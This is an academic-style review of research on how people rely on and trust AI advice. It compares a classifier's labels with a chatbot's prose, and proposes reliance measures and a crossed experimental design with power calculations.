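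A chatbot rarely gives a numerical confidence level that people could align their own confidence with. It conveys confidence through its wording, and in the experiments with hedged explanations, that wording changed how much people believed its answers. No one has tested whether a chatbot's assured tone also makes people more confident in the answers they reach without its help.

### Writing with a model, turn by turn

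In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) followed both beliefs through a longer collaboration. The 302 participants were native English speakers who had used a language model in the previous month. They had 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words, with GPT-4.1 in a panel beside the text. After each exchange with the model, they rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that they could complete the task on their own and how much they trusted the model to support them.

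Self-efficacy fell by an average of 0.115 points per exchange, and trust in the model rose by 0.111. Over an average session of 4.7 exchanges, trust rose by about one point relative to self-efficacy. Self-efficacy fell less among people who trusted the model more, so trust did not simply replace it.

Most participants' self-efficacy and trust changed little. Park and colleagues counted only changes of at least two points. By that standard, self-efficacy was stable for 57% of participants, ended lower for 27% and higher for 4%, and dropped and then recovered for 11%. Trust was stable for 76%, ended higher for 16% and ended lower for 1%.

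The imbalance in self-efficacy is less striking than it looks, because participants began with an average rating of about 6 out of 7, and someone who starts at 6 cannot rise by two points. Some of the early changes may also reflect the essay's difficulty, since the first self-efficacy question asked about academic writing in general, while the later ones asked about this particular essay. The rise in trust is more convincing, because trust also started high and had more room to fall than to rise.

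The study's most important limitation is that every participant had access to the model. Half an hour of timed writing might lower people's confidence even without AI. The study had no group that wrote alone, so it can't show that the model caused the drop. It also had no group that used an older tool, such as a grammar checker, so it can't show that the effect is specific to generative AI.

People's requests to the model were related to changes in their self-efficacy. Those whose self-efficacy fell asked the model to edit their text more often than those whose self-efficacy stayed stable, and they more often followed a request for a draft with a request for edits. Those whose self-efficacy recovered asked for feedback more often than those whose self-efficacy stayed down. Park and colleagues suggest that feedback leaves the writer in charge of the revision, while direct editing hands it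 to the model. That is plausible, but writers who have already lost faith in their essays would also be more likely to ask the model to fix them.

The fall in self-efficacy seems to conflict with the second event-planning study, where advice left average self-confidence unchanged. The wording of the questions may explain this. Park and colleagues asked whether people could do the task "on your own". Colombatto and colleagues asked how confident people had been in planning the event, and someone who had just used a good list from GPT-4 could reasonably take that help into account when answering. Advice could lower people's confidence in what they can do alone and raise their confidence in what they can do with help, and a question that doesn't distinguish the two would show no change.

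### Misjudging the benefit

People can also misjudge how much the AI has helped them. Colombatto and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fernandes and colleagues in which 246 people used ChatGPT on 20 logical reasoning problems from the American law school admission test. They scored about 3 points higher than people who had taken the test without AI. They were right that the AI had helped, but they overestimated their scores by about 4 points.

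In a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, experienced software developers were wrong even about whether AI had helped them. The 16 developers supplied 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but it increased that time by 19%. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had saved them 20%.

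The slowdown finding applies to the tools of early 2025. METR's 2026 follow-up suggested a speedup, but METR considered the estimate unreliable because many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The mistake that developers in the first study made about their own speed is of more lasting interest. They got feedback on whether their code worked, but they could not compare how long the same task would take with and without AI.

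*College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026) measured how well students notice AI's influence on their answers. The 342 students gave a first answer to each reasoning task and then a final one. A third of them worked alone, a third could discuss the task with ChatGPT between the two answers, and a third could do the same but then completed a short reflection exercise before their final answer. Access to ChatGPT raised students' confidence in their final answers. Students accepted 62.4% of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations without the reflection exercise and 39.7% with it. Those who completed the exercise also gave reports of how much they had relied on ChatGPT that better matched their behaviour.

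Ren also asked students what had caused their right and wrong answers. The short reflection exercise halved self-serving bias, the tendency to take credit for successes and blame failures on something else. The index of this bias was 0.42 with ChatGPT alone and 0.21 with the exercise. People have a similar bias when they work alone, so the comparison does not show that ChatGPT creates it.

The chess players in Chong and colleagues' study made the opposite mistake and blamed themselves for errors that the AI had caused. This contrast suggests, but does not establish, that people may blame themselves when they work with a predictive system and blame the system when it is a chatbot, because the two studies also differ in their tasks, their participants and how they measured blame.

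### What the two can do together

The classical rule has a person choose between relying on the system and relying on themselves, which leaves out a third option, working with the system. Joint efficacy is a person's belief about how well they would do by working with it.

Suppose the officer is right on 65% of applications and the classifier on 80%, and their mistakes are independent. She might have high hopes for the partnership because at least one of them is right on 93% of applications, but she would reach 93% only if she always knew which to believe on the 41% where they disagree. If she flipped a coin each time they disagreed, she would be right 72.5% of the time, compared with 80% if she always followed the classifier. Joint efficacy therefore also depends on her belief about how well she can tell good advice from bad. People are often poor at this, as the experiments on explanations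 showed.

People can make better decisions by working with a system that is less accurate than they are. If a person is right about 80% of the time, and an alarm that is right 70% of the time makes independent mistakes, someone who combined the two perfectly would be right about 83% of the time. She would let the alarm sway her on close calls and ignore it on clear ones. In Wiczorek and Meyer's older study, students used the weaker alarm, although it was less accurate than they were. Wiczorek and Meyer call this misuse, because under the classical rule people should ignore such a system, and suggest that the students were treating the alarm as a teammate. The students may have been right to use the alarm, whether or not they used it well.

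Few studies measure joint efficacy directly. *As Confidence Aligns* reports a related measure, people's confidence in their final decisions. This was on average within 3.0 points of the classifier's confidence, compared with 7.9 points for their first answers. However, 88% of the final decisions agreed with the classifier, so much of this confidence may be in the classifier's answer rather than in the partnership.

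### Who deserves the credit

The officer can judge the partnership accurately only if she knows who contributed what. With a classifier, she can keep a simple record by writing down her own view before she sees the label, then noting the label, her decision, and whether the borrower later repaid. Each case gives her some evidence of her own accuracy and the classifier's, and the cases where they disagreed show how well she chooses between them.

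A co-written assessment leaves no such record. If she starts from the chatbot's draft, she never finds out what she would have written without it. Her contribution is also hard to separate from the chatbot's, since her question may have led to the useful paragraph and she may have misread a fact the chatbot supplied. Park and colleagues describe this as an imbalance in which writers keep getting evidence of the model's competence but little of their own. This would explain why trust rose and self-efficacy fell, though their experiment did not test it.

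People have some awareness of which parts of a text they wrote. In the essay study, participants whose self-efficacy fell had adopted more of the model's wording and ideas than those whose self-efficacy stayed stable, and they felt less like the author of the result. But this is a difference between groups, and it doesn't show that individuals knew which good sentences were their own.

A clear record of who contributed what doesn't guarantee that people will divide credit fairly either. Chong and colleagues' players picked their own moves before deciding with the AI's help, and Ren's students answered on their own before consulting ChatGPT. Both groups still divided the blame badly, although they had the information they needed. Co-writing removes this information, which people often fail to use even when they have it.

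No study covered here gave people the same task with a label in one group and a draft in the other, and then asked them how much of the result was their own work. The event planners, the essay writers and Ren's students worked either with a language model's text or without AI, and the income predictors worked only with a classifier. It is reasonable to expect that credit is harder to assign for a text, because the officer has less information to judge by. It is unknown how much harder it is, or whether she would give too much credit to the chatbot or to herself.

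## Measuring reliance on a label and on a text

The loan officer often can't say how much of an assessment is her own work, so researchers have to infer her reliance from what she does. This is fairly simple with the classifier, because she either accepts its label or rejects it. With the chatbot, she can copy a paragraph, correct a figure, borrow an idea in her own words, check a claim against the bank statement, or ask again. A reported reliance of 60% may therefore be the share of labels accepted in a classifier study but the share of matching words in a chatbot study.

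### Agreement, switching and the two relative rates

Suppose the officer and a colleague each judge the same 20 applications, see the classifier's labels, and then give final answers. Each initially judges 13 applications correctly, and the classifier labels 16 correctly. Neither changes an answer that matches the classifier's label.

| First answer | Classifier | Applications | Officer switches | Colleague switches |
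|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the AI's. The switching rate is the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. (Some researchers divide by all cases instead, which would turn the officer's 67% into 30%.) Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, split switching into two rates according to who was right:

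relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases where the person was wrong and the advice right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases where the person was right and the advice wrong

| Measure | Officer | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 17/20 = 85% | 13/20 = 65% |
| Switching rate | 6/9 = 67% | 2/9 = 22% |
| Relative AI reliance | 4/6 = 67% | 2/6 = 33% |
| Relative self-reliance | 1/3 = 33% | 3/3 = 100% |
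| Final accuracy | 15/20 = 75% | 15/20 = 75% |

The agreement rate is the easiest measure to misread, because someone who ignored the classifier would still agree with it on 11 of the 20 applications, or 55%. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten took the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, which leaves out cases where the person had already made the same mistake, and ten used an older one that counts every acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance. By the older definition, the officer overrelied in three of the four cases where the classifier was wrong. By the newer one, which leaves out the case where she had made the same mistake herself, she overrelied in two of three.

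The two relative rates have to be read together. Someone who switched at random in 30% of disagreements would have a relative AI reliance of about 30% and a relative self-reliance of about 70%, even with no ability to tell good advice from bad. On yes-or-no questions, people show that ability only if their two rates add up to more than 100%.

Schemmer and colleagues' own results come close to this random pattern. They asked 200 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and chose the reviews so that the classifier was right about half of them. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance 71.9%. People therefore switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as to right advice, so they seem mainly to have been reluctant to switch at all, although Schemmer and colleagues took the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.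 When the classifier highlighted the words behind its prediction, people switched to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice about 31% of the time, which is better, though still modest, evidence that they could tell right advice from wrong.

Other experiments show why one of the rates is not enough. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance, as one would expect if people simply followed more advice, right or wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When advice is usually right, following more of it can raise such a score. The explanations had no reliably different effect on right and wrong advice, so the gain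 is not evidence that people became better at telling right advice from wrong.

### Relying at the wrong rate or on the wrong cases

The officer and her colleague are equally accurate but have different problems. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) offer a way to distinguish these problems in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from one's own, which is the switching rate above. They then compare a person's score with the score an ideal decision-maker could achieve by choosing between the same two answers.

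The calculation needs four scores:

- *R*₀, the score from always following whichever of the two is better overall. Here that is the classifier, with 80%.
- *R*, the best score from choosing case by case. If the files contain enough information to show who is right in each disagreement, this is 19 out of 20, or 95%.
- *R*ₘ, the best score available to someone who switches exactly as often as the person in question.
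- *B*, the person's actual score, which is 75% for both.

The loss then has two parts:

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) / (*R* − *R*₀)

discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀)

The officer switched in six of the nine disagreements, and the classifier was right in six of them. Her rate was therefore perfect. An ideal decision-maker with the same rate would have scored 95%, so her reliance loss is zero and her discrimination loss is 20/15, or 1.33. The colleague switched only twice, and was right to do so both times. Nobody who switched only twice could have scored above 75%, so the colleague's discrimination loss is zero and the reliance loss is 1.33. (A loss above 1 means that the person would have done better by always following the classifier.)

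The colleague should follow the classifier more often, and might do so after learning how accurate it is. The officer instead needs a better way to tell which labels to believe.

But the result depends on what the officer can learn from the files. If all nine disagreements looked alike, her best policy would be to follow the classifier every time. She would then be relying on it too little, even though two of her mistakes came from accepting wrong labels. Guo and colleagues point to this contradiction in the usual definition of overreliance, which judges each decision by its outcome rather than by what the person could have known. In this version of the example, *R* equals *R*₀, so choosing case by case gains nothing and the two formulas divide by zero.

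The framework allows only two choices, the person's answer or the AI's. This works for a label, but it doesn't cover an officer who corrects one paragraph of the chatbot's text and keeps the other three.

### Similarity and retained text

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, ask whether someone who accepts a language model's argument but not its recommendation has relied on the model. Agreement and switching rates are not enough to tell. For generated text, they suggest measures such as similarity in meaning and edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another.

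A person's writing can resemble an AI suggestion they have never read. Welzel and Vincent (2026) measured this resemblance in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*. They had 47 people write two short pieces about an O. Henry story, one with an AI suggestion and one without. They then compared every piece with the suggestion for that task, including the pieces by people who had not seen it.

Pieces written with the suggestion averaged 0.676 on a measure of similarity in meaning that runs from −1 to 1, and those written without it averaged 0.642, a difference that was not statistically significant. Almost all of the similarity came from writing about the same story, so a researcher who saw only the 0.676 could easily mistake it for heavy reliance. Word overlap, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number that appear in either, was 0.108 with the suggestion and 0.093 without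 it.

Similarity measures can also miss reliance. In one task the AI suggested a complete answer, and in the other only an outline. The complete answer had the larger effect on wording, yet 22 people said they had used the outline and 15 said they had used the complete answer. Many said they took direction rather than words from the suggestion. An essay built entirely on an outline may share few words with it.

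The event-planning experiments by Colombatto and colleagues had a similar baseline. When people asked for the AI's plan, 53% of their own plans were more than 80% similar to it, compared with 5% when they declined it. In the second study, which randomly assigned whether people saw the AI's plan, the figures were 25% for those who saw it and 1% for those who didn't. The baselines are low, so most of this similarity must come from the advice. The drop from 53% to 25% may be partly because people who ask for a plan are more willing to copy it, though the format and completeness of the plans also changed between the studies.

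Edit distance treats all characters alike. If the chatbot writes "The applicant has $900 in savings." and the officer changes the figure to $90, she has deleted one of 34 characters and kept 97% of the sentence, although she rejected its only important claim. Edit distance also can't distinguish an officer who keeps a sentence after checking it from one who keeps it without checking.

Programming studies often measure how much AI-written code people accept or keep. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) notes that acceptance is harder to measure when code comes from a chat window than when the editor suggests it in place.

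*Offloading Score* (2026) proposes measuring the work saved instead. For each step done with AI, it estimates the steps a person would have needed without AI, then calculates the share that the AI saved. The score differed significantly between two groups (*p* = 0.018), but the share of AI code they kept, 15.2% and 5.2%, did not (*p* = 0.072). The two *p*-values are too close to show that one measure is better. Still, measuring saved work can capture reliance that the share of code kept misses, because someone can delete all of the AI's code after it has shown her how to solve the problem. But this requires researchers to guess how she would have worked alone.

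None of these measures can identify overreliance by itself, because copying a correct paragraph may be what the officer should do. Welzel and Vincent did not assess whether using the suggestions made people's work better or worse, so they call what they measured "adoption".

### Requests and checks

Researchers can also record whether people ask for advice. With a classifier, the label usually appears automatically, so there is no request to count. Where people have to ask, a request shows interest but not necessarily reliance, since the officer may want a second opinion that she intends to ignore. In Colombatto and colleagues' first study, people who used generative AI more often in daily life were no more likely to ask for a plan, but their plans were slightly more similar to the AI's. Requests and similarity therefore don't measure the same thing. A repeated request is just as ambiguous,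 because the officer may be testing the chatbot's consistency or looking for an answer she prefers.

Checking is closer to what researchers want to know about overreliance, but records of it can also mislead. People may skip a source because they already know the answer, or click on it without reading it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest planting errors and recording whether people catch them. This works better for false statements than for omissions, such as the steps missing from the AI's event plans, which most people who planned alone also left out.

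### Questionnaires in place of behaviour

Asking people how much they trust a system avoids these problems, and the same questions seem to fit both a classifier and a chatbot. Raees and Papangelis say that research on AI-assisted decisions has mostly used trust measures to assess how people use these systems. They included only studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, so their counts can't show how often researchers use a questionnaire instead of measuring behaviour. Only 22 of 729 search results met all their criteria, and 20 of those 22 papers also asked for subjective ratings, most often of confidence.

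A questionnaire is a weak substitute for observing behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a scale of trust and willingness to rely followed the AI's advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so the scale explained about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Scores also correlated positively, though more weakly, with use of the AI's explanations, and negatively with use of the underlying evidence.

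### When two trust scores can be compared

Even as a measure of attitude, a trust score can be compared across systems only if the scale works the same way for both. Researchers call this measurement invariance. They usually model the answer to each question as

answer = intercept + loading × trust + error

The loading is how strongly the answer depends on trust, and the intercept is where the answer starts regardless of trust. Researchers then test three conditions, each stricter than the last:

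- **Configural invariance:** the same questions belong together for both systems.
- **Metric invariance:** the loadings are equal, so a given difference in trust changes the answers equally.
- **Scalar invariance:** the intercepts are equal too, so people with equal trust give equal answers on average. Comparing average scores requires this.

Suppose a trust scale has four questions, each answered from 1 to 7, and one asks whether the system is consistent. Someone who trusts a classifier and a chatbot equally might answer 5 to every question about the classifier, but give the chatbot a 3 for consistency because its wording changes, and 5 on the other three questions. The averages would be 5.0 for the classifier and 4.5 for the chatbot. The difference comes entirely from the consistency question, which has a lower intercept for the chatbot, and not from lower trust.

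Loadings could differ as well. Schemmer and colleagues' trust scale included the statement "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind". Their AI was a classifier that labelled hotel reviews, so it is hard to know how people interpreted the statement. For a chatbot that gives personal advice, the same statement might be central to trust.

The scales often cover different things. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) lists one scale for generative chatbots that includes attachment, faith and institutional credibility, and another for automated and AI systems that covers confidence, reliability and overall trust. A single scale may also measure more than one attitude. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) tested a widely used automation scale on AI, including a chatbot, and compared a one-factor model with a model that has separate factors for trust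 and distrust. If trust and distrust were separate for chatbots but opposites for classifiers, the scale would fail at the configural stage.

To test for invariance, researchers add each set of equality constraints and check how much worse the model fits. *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025), which tests a scale of problematic generative AI use, applies common limits of a 0.010 fall in CFI, an index of fit, and a 0.015 rise in RMSEA, an index of misfit.

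Scales often fail the test for equal intercepts. In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), a trust scale had equal loadings across nationalities, but the researchers had to let some intercepts vary. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) measures perceived threat rather than trust, but it is more relevant to comparing systems because it tested the same questions on three areas of AI use. The loadings were equal across areas, but requiring equal intercepts made the fit significantly worse until the researchers exempted one question. If changing the area of use can shift an intercept, changing from a classifier to a chatbot probably can too. Researchers can still compare averages when only a few questions fail, if the model lets those questions' intercepts differ.

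### A common measure based on claims

The simplest way to get comparable behaviour is to make the chatbot give a label. *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023) gave 118 students multiple-choice questions with answers from a GPT model, some with a written justification. The justifications did not significantly change how far students moved towards the advice on average, but students who received them were better at telling when it was right. However, this design would count a student who learned a useful fact from the justification and then chose a different answer as having ignored the advice.

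A broader measure would split both outputs into separate claims or decisions, and score each for whether it was right and whether the person adopted it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest something close to this when they list "component-level acceptance" among possible measures. The person would write down her own answers first, so that researchers could set aside claims she already believed. The remaining claims are new to her or contradict her, and give two rates:

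adoption of right claims = right new claims adopted / all right new claims

adoption of wrong claims = wrong new claims adopted / all wrong new claims

A yes-or-no label contains one claim, which is new only when it contradicts the person's first answer. For such labels, the first rate equals relative AI reliance, and the second equals 100% minus relative self-reliance. The measure therefore gives the usual result for a classifier and can also be used for text.

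With the classifier, the officer adopted 67% of right claims and 67% of wrong ones. Suppose the chatbot's assessment contains 12 checkable claims, five of which were already in her notes. Of the other seven, five are right and two are wrong. She adopts four of the right claims and one of the wrong ones, or 80% and 50%. If this pattern held over many applications, it would mean she was better at telling right claims from wrong ones in the chatbot's text than in the classifier's labels.

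For a fair comparison, both systems should address the same questions. The classifier could return separate labels for income, missed payments and default risk, and the chatbot could cover those points in prose. Because claims in one text affect each other, the analysis should treat the seven new claims as a single reading, not as seven independent decisions.

The officer's notes won't contain everything she knows, so Welzel and Vincent's baseline would help. If 15% of people who never saw the chatbot's text made a particular claim, and 60% of those who saw it did, the text accounts for 45 of the 60 percentage points. This method also avoids asking people for a first answer, since asking may change how they read the advice.

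Splitting a text into claims has costs:

- Someone has to decide where one claim ends. "Thin savings and a missed payment" could count as one claim or two, and the rates depend on the choice.
- Claims differ in importance. A wrong debt figure should count for more than a wrong job title, so researchers need weights, such as the expected cost of each error.
- An omission gives the officer nothing to adopt. A separate list of points that a complete assessment should cover could catch a missing second mortgage.
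- Some advice is neither right nor wrong when she reads it. Ibrahim and colleagues would judge such reliance by whether the user achieves her goal, but a sound loan can still go bad if the borrower falls ill.

The measure also misses influence that doesn't take the form of a claim. A chatbot can change which risk the officer considers first, how worried she sounds, or when she stops looking for problems. If she asks it to criticize her draft and then rewrites the draft with her own arguments, she may have relied on it heavily without adopting any of its claims.

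## Study designs that would find the boundaries

With a common measure, researchers could compare how much the loan officer relies on each of her tools. Suppose that when a tool contradicts her, she adopts the chatbot's answer 70% of the time and the classifier's 50% of the time. The 20-point gap could come from the chatbot's higher accuracy, its prose, the easier questions she asks it, or its fame. Comparing the two tools measures only the combined effect of these differences, and testing more loan officers would only make that measurement more precise.

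Statistical adjustment can't divide up the total effect either. To separate the effect of a system's fame from that of its prose, researchers would need data on an obscure system that writes well or a famous one that returns only labels, and a study of one classifier and one chatbot includes neither. The experiment by Lei and colleagues had a similar problem because the task changed along with the type of AI.

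Medical researchers face this difficulty too. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting to breastfeed, which can mean feeding for weeks or months, with or without a supplement, at the breast or from a bottle. The effect on a baby's weight depends on which of these the mother does. "Using a chatbot" is at least as vague. A bank choosing between two finished products may need only the total difference between them, but it can't use that difference to predict what will happen if the vendor makes the chatbot return a label.

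### Changing one thing at a time

The simplest design changes only how the source is described. Researchers show two groups the same answers, but tell one group that they come from a predictive model and the other that they come from a chatbot. The Helsinki experiment by Herold and colleagues is a template for doing this without deceiving anyone. They first collected real results from every source, then showed participants only sequences of successes and failures that every source had produced.

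To give a classifier and a chatbot the same track record on loans, researchers could have both judge 1,000 past applications. If each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will be right on about 640 applications and both wrong on about 40. From these 680, the researchers can select 30, say 21 that both systems got right and nine that both got wrong, and truthfully present the results as either system's record.

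In two studies with 397 and 622 people, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, called a decision-making system by different terms, such as "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". The term affected how complex the system seemed and how people rated it, including how much they trusted it. Two descriptions being compared should therefore differ only in the words that identify the type of system.

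The word "chatbot" may change how accurate people assume a system is. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) gives a parallel from survey research, where changing an applicant's race on a CV may also change what readers infer about social class. Most such experiments don't measure these changes in belief, perhaps because asking about beliefs could influence participants' other answers. Researchers could ask only a random half of participants what accuracy they expect, and separately choose a random half to be told the true figure. If the description affects only people who weren't told the figure, it probably works by changing the accuracy they expect.

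To test the effect of output consistency, a study could give two groups the same description and equally accurate answers. Questions would repeat, with one group seeing the same stored answer each time and the other seeing a new draw from a set of stored answers. Swoopes and colleagues instead showed participants ten answers at once and told them to imagine having asked on ten separate occasions. This is convenient, but people may react more strongly when they get a second answer after acting on the first.

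The effect of prose is harder to isolate, because explanations like those Kim and colleagues used add information as well as sentences. A cleaner comparison would give the label group a list of the same facts, such as thin savings and a steady job.

A study could test how people judge a system that they use for several tasks. One group would use it for 30 loan applications, and another for ten letters, ten spreadsheets and then ten loan applications. Before the last ten applications, both groups would estimate how often the system is right about loans. If it is right equally often for both groups, the difference between their estimates would show how much less people learn about its accuracy on loans from letters and spreadsheets than from other loans.

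Researchers should also vary which task goes with which level of accuracy. Biswas and colleagues used the same pairing for everyone. As they explain, each person had to meet several levels of accuracy for carryover to be measurable, but the pairing can still differ between people. Three accuracy levels can be matched to three tasks in six ways, and researchers could assign each participant one of the six at random.

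A study could give feedback to one group, withhold it from a second, and let a third buy it, for instance by giving up one cent of a five-cent bonus to see the right answer. Ahana Biswas's simulation in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) assumes that people learn the truth about an AI's answer only when they check it, and otherwise get a noisier and overly favourable impression. Paid feedback would test that assumption. It would also show whether people buy less feedback when the AI's answer comes as prose. If so, they would learn less from the same record.

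### A crossed experiment

To learn whether one change alters the effect of another, researchers have to test every combination of the changes in one experiment, rather than each change in a separate one. For example, people might forgive a chatbot for changing its answer but not a statistical model. Combining two descriptions of the system, fixed or varying answers, and labels or prose gives eight groups.

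All eight combinations are possible. A chatbot returns only a label if instructed to, as in the Osaka study of ChatGPT's advice, and its answers stay fixed if the bank stores the first one and reuses it. Software can turn a statistical model's result into sentences. The statistical model's answers can also vary if the bank trains ten versions on different samples of past loans and picks one at random for each request.

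Each participant would belong to one group and work through 40 cases in three blocks. Before the first block, they would estimate how likely the system is to be right on the next case. They would also say how one right or one wrong answer would change that estimate, which measures the belief's weight, or how firmly they hold it. Finally, they would estimate how many of ten applications they could judge correctly alone (self-efficacy) and with the system (joint efficacy).

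The first block has ten loan applications. Participants say whether they think the borrower repaid, see the system's answer, and can change their own. They then put the same question to the system again, see its second answer, and make a final decision. Only after that do they learn what the borrower did. The researchers would arrange the system's answers like this:

| System's two answers | Applications with fixed answers | Applications with varying answers |
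|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 7 | 5 |
| Wrong both times | 3 | 1 |
| Right, then wrong | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong, then right | 0 | 2 |

The two kinds of system differ in consistency but have the same accuracy. In both columns, seven of the ten first answers and seven of the ten second answers are right. Four conflicts in ten is realistic for independent answers, since a system that is right 70% of the time would give conflicting answers 42% of the time.

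The second block has 20 new applications in random order, with one system answer each, 14 of them right. Because the answers no longer vary, any remaining difference in behavior between the fixed-answer and varying-answer groups must come from what they saw in the first block. On half of the applications, participants give their own answer, then see the system's and can switch to it. On the other half, they decide whether to let the system answer before seeing its answer. Prose can directly influence a decision to switch, but it can influence a decision made in advance only through what participants already think of the system.

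In the third block, participants use the same system to check ten business letters for factual errors, and it is right about seven of them. Throughout the second and third blocks, participants learn the right answer after each case and estimate how likely the system is to be right on the next one. Their first estimate for the letters shows how much of their belief about the system's accuracy on loans carries over. They answer the two efficacy questions again after each block, and every right final answer earns a bonus.

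In the label groups, only the verdict can vary, while in the prose groups the wording varies too. Two extra groups, one for each description, could see the wording change while the verdict stays the same. This would show whether rephrasing alone makes a system look unreliable.

### What each possible answer predicts

The three possible answers to how reliance on the two kinds of system compares lead to different predictions:

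| Measure | Findings hold unchanged | Same process, different parameters | Difference in kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | Same under both descriptions | Differs by description | Differs, but predicts little about later reliance |
| Updating rate | Same in all eight groups | Differs between groups, but one average rate fits each group | No single rate describes the prose groups |
| Carryover to letters | Same in all groups | Larger in some groups | Depends on how people used the text more than on what they last believed |
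| Effect of belief on reliance | Same in all groups | Stronger in some groups | Weak or absent with prose |
| Response to conflicting answers | Belief and switching fall equally under both descriptions | Both fall, but further in some groups | Both fall with labels, while readers of prose combine the two answers |

For the "different parameters" column, researchers have to say in advance which groups will differ. They might predict that the chatbot description increases carryover, because people know that chatbots do many jobs, but that prose has no effect. If prose increases carryover and the description doesn't, their prediction has failed, even though the parameters differ.

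The experiment is slightly biased against finding a difference in kind, because every verdict is right or wrong and people can only accept or reject it. On a few applications, participants could also write two sentences explaining their decision, and researchers would score each claim in them. If readers of prose often reject the verdict but adopt the reasoning, and readers of lists don't, a record of accepted and rejected verdicts misses part of how people rely on text.

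### Comparing the processes

Two groups can end up relying on a system equally for different reasons. One might start at 90% and fall to 70% after seeing errors, while the other starts at 70% and ignores the evidence. To tell them apart, researchers have to estimate the steps of the process:

starting belief = group average + personal difference

change in belief = updating rate × change under Bayes' rule + noise

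first belief about letters = constant + carryover × last belief about loans + noise

log-odds of delegating = constant + *b* × belief − *s* × self-efficacy

Here *b* is the belief-to-reliance slope, and *s* is the corresponding slope for self-efficacy. A hierarchical model estimates all the parameters together. Each group has its own average starting belief, updating rate, carryover and slope, and individuals vary around those averages. Thirty updates are too few to measure one person's updating rate well, so the model moves uncertain individual estimates towards the group's average. If the model allows for error in the reported beliefs, the estimate of *b* also reflects that uncertainty.

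The model also needs a part for reports that don't change, because two groups could have the same average updating rate but very different shares of unchanged reports. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas and colleagues propose modeling separately whether evidence changes a belief, how much the belief changes, and how people round the result when they report it.

They also generated artificial reports from known rules to test how well their analysis could identify the rule behind a series of reports. With ten trials per task, the analysis identified the rule of never updating in 60% of cases, but some other rules in only 4%. Anyone planning the crossed experiment should run such a simulation first. The second block has 20 applications partly because ten provide so little information about which rule a person is following.

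*b* also may not measure a causal effect, because people who like AI may both report high beliefs and delegate often, even if neither causes the other. *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) describes a solution, which is to randomly assign information that changes beliefs and then measure how much behaviour changes. The crossed experiment already provides such information, because the order of right and wrong answers is random and some people see most of the errors early. If seeing them early lowers belief by 8 points and delegation by 3 points, each point of belief changes delegation by about 0.4 points. This assumes that errors affect delegation only through belief. If they also annoy people, the estimate will be too high.

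### How many people it takes

The original analysis by Biswas and colleagues gives a basis for planning. With 240 people, and with a standard weight filling in for missing ones, they estimated an updating rate of 0.49 with a standard error of 0.05. If two groups of 240 each use a different system, the standard error of the difference between their updating rates is

√(0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.071

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level, the true difference must be 2.80 standard errors (1.96 for the significance test plus 0.84 for the power). That is 2.80 × 0.071, or about 0.20. Two such groups could therefore distinguish an updating rate of 0.5 from 0.7 but would probably miss the difference between 0.5 and 0.6. To detect a difference of 0.10, researchers would need

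people per group = 240 × 2 × (2.80 × 0.05 / 0.10)² ≈ 940

The same calculation works for the other parameters that the study reported with standard errors:

| Parameter | Estimate | Standard error | Detectable difference, 240 per group | Detectable difference, 940 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating rate | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Carryover | 0.30 | 0.043 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Belief-to-reliance slope | 1.92 | 0.32 | 1.27 | 0.64 |

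The last row shows that even with 940 people per group, the study would reliably detect a change in the slope only if it were about a third or more. The crossed experiment would be somewhat less sensitive to carryover and to changes in the slope, because each person changes task once instead of twice and makes fewer decisions to delegate.

Testing all three changes in one crossed experiment takes fewer participants than testing each separately. With 235 participants in each of the eight groups, or 1,880 in all, 940 people see each description, 940 see each kind of consistency, and 940 see each format. Three separate experiments with groups of 940 would need 5,640 participants. The crossed design has this advantage only for average effects. To test whether varying answers change the effect of the description, researchers compare two differences, which doubles the standard error. With 1,880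 people, they could detect an interaction only if it were 0.20 or larger, and detecting one of 0.10 would take about 7,500.

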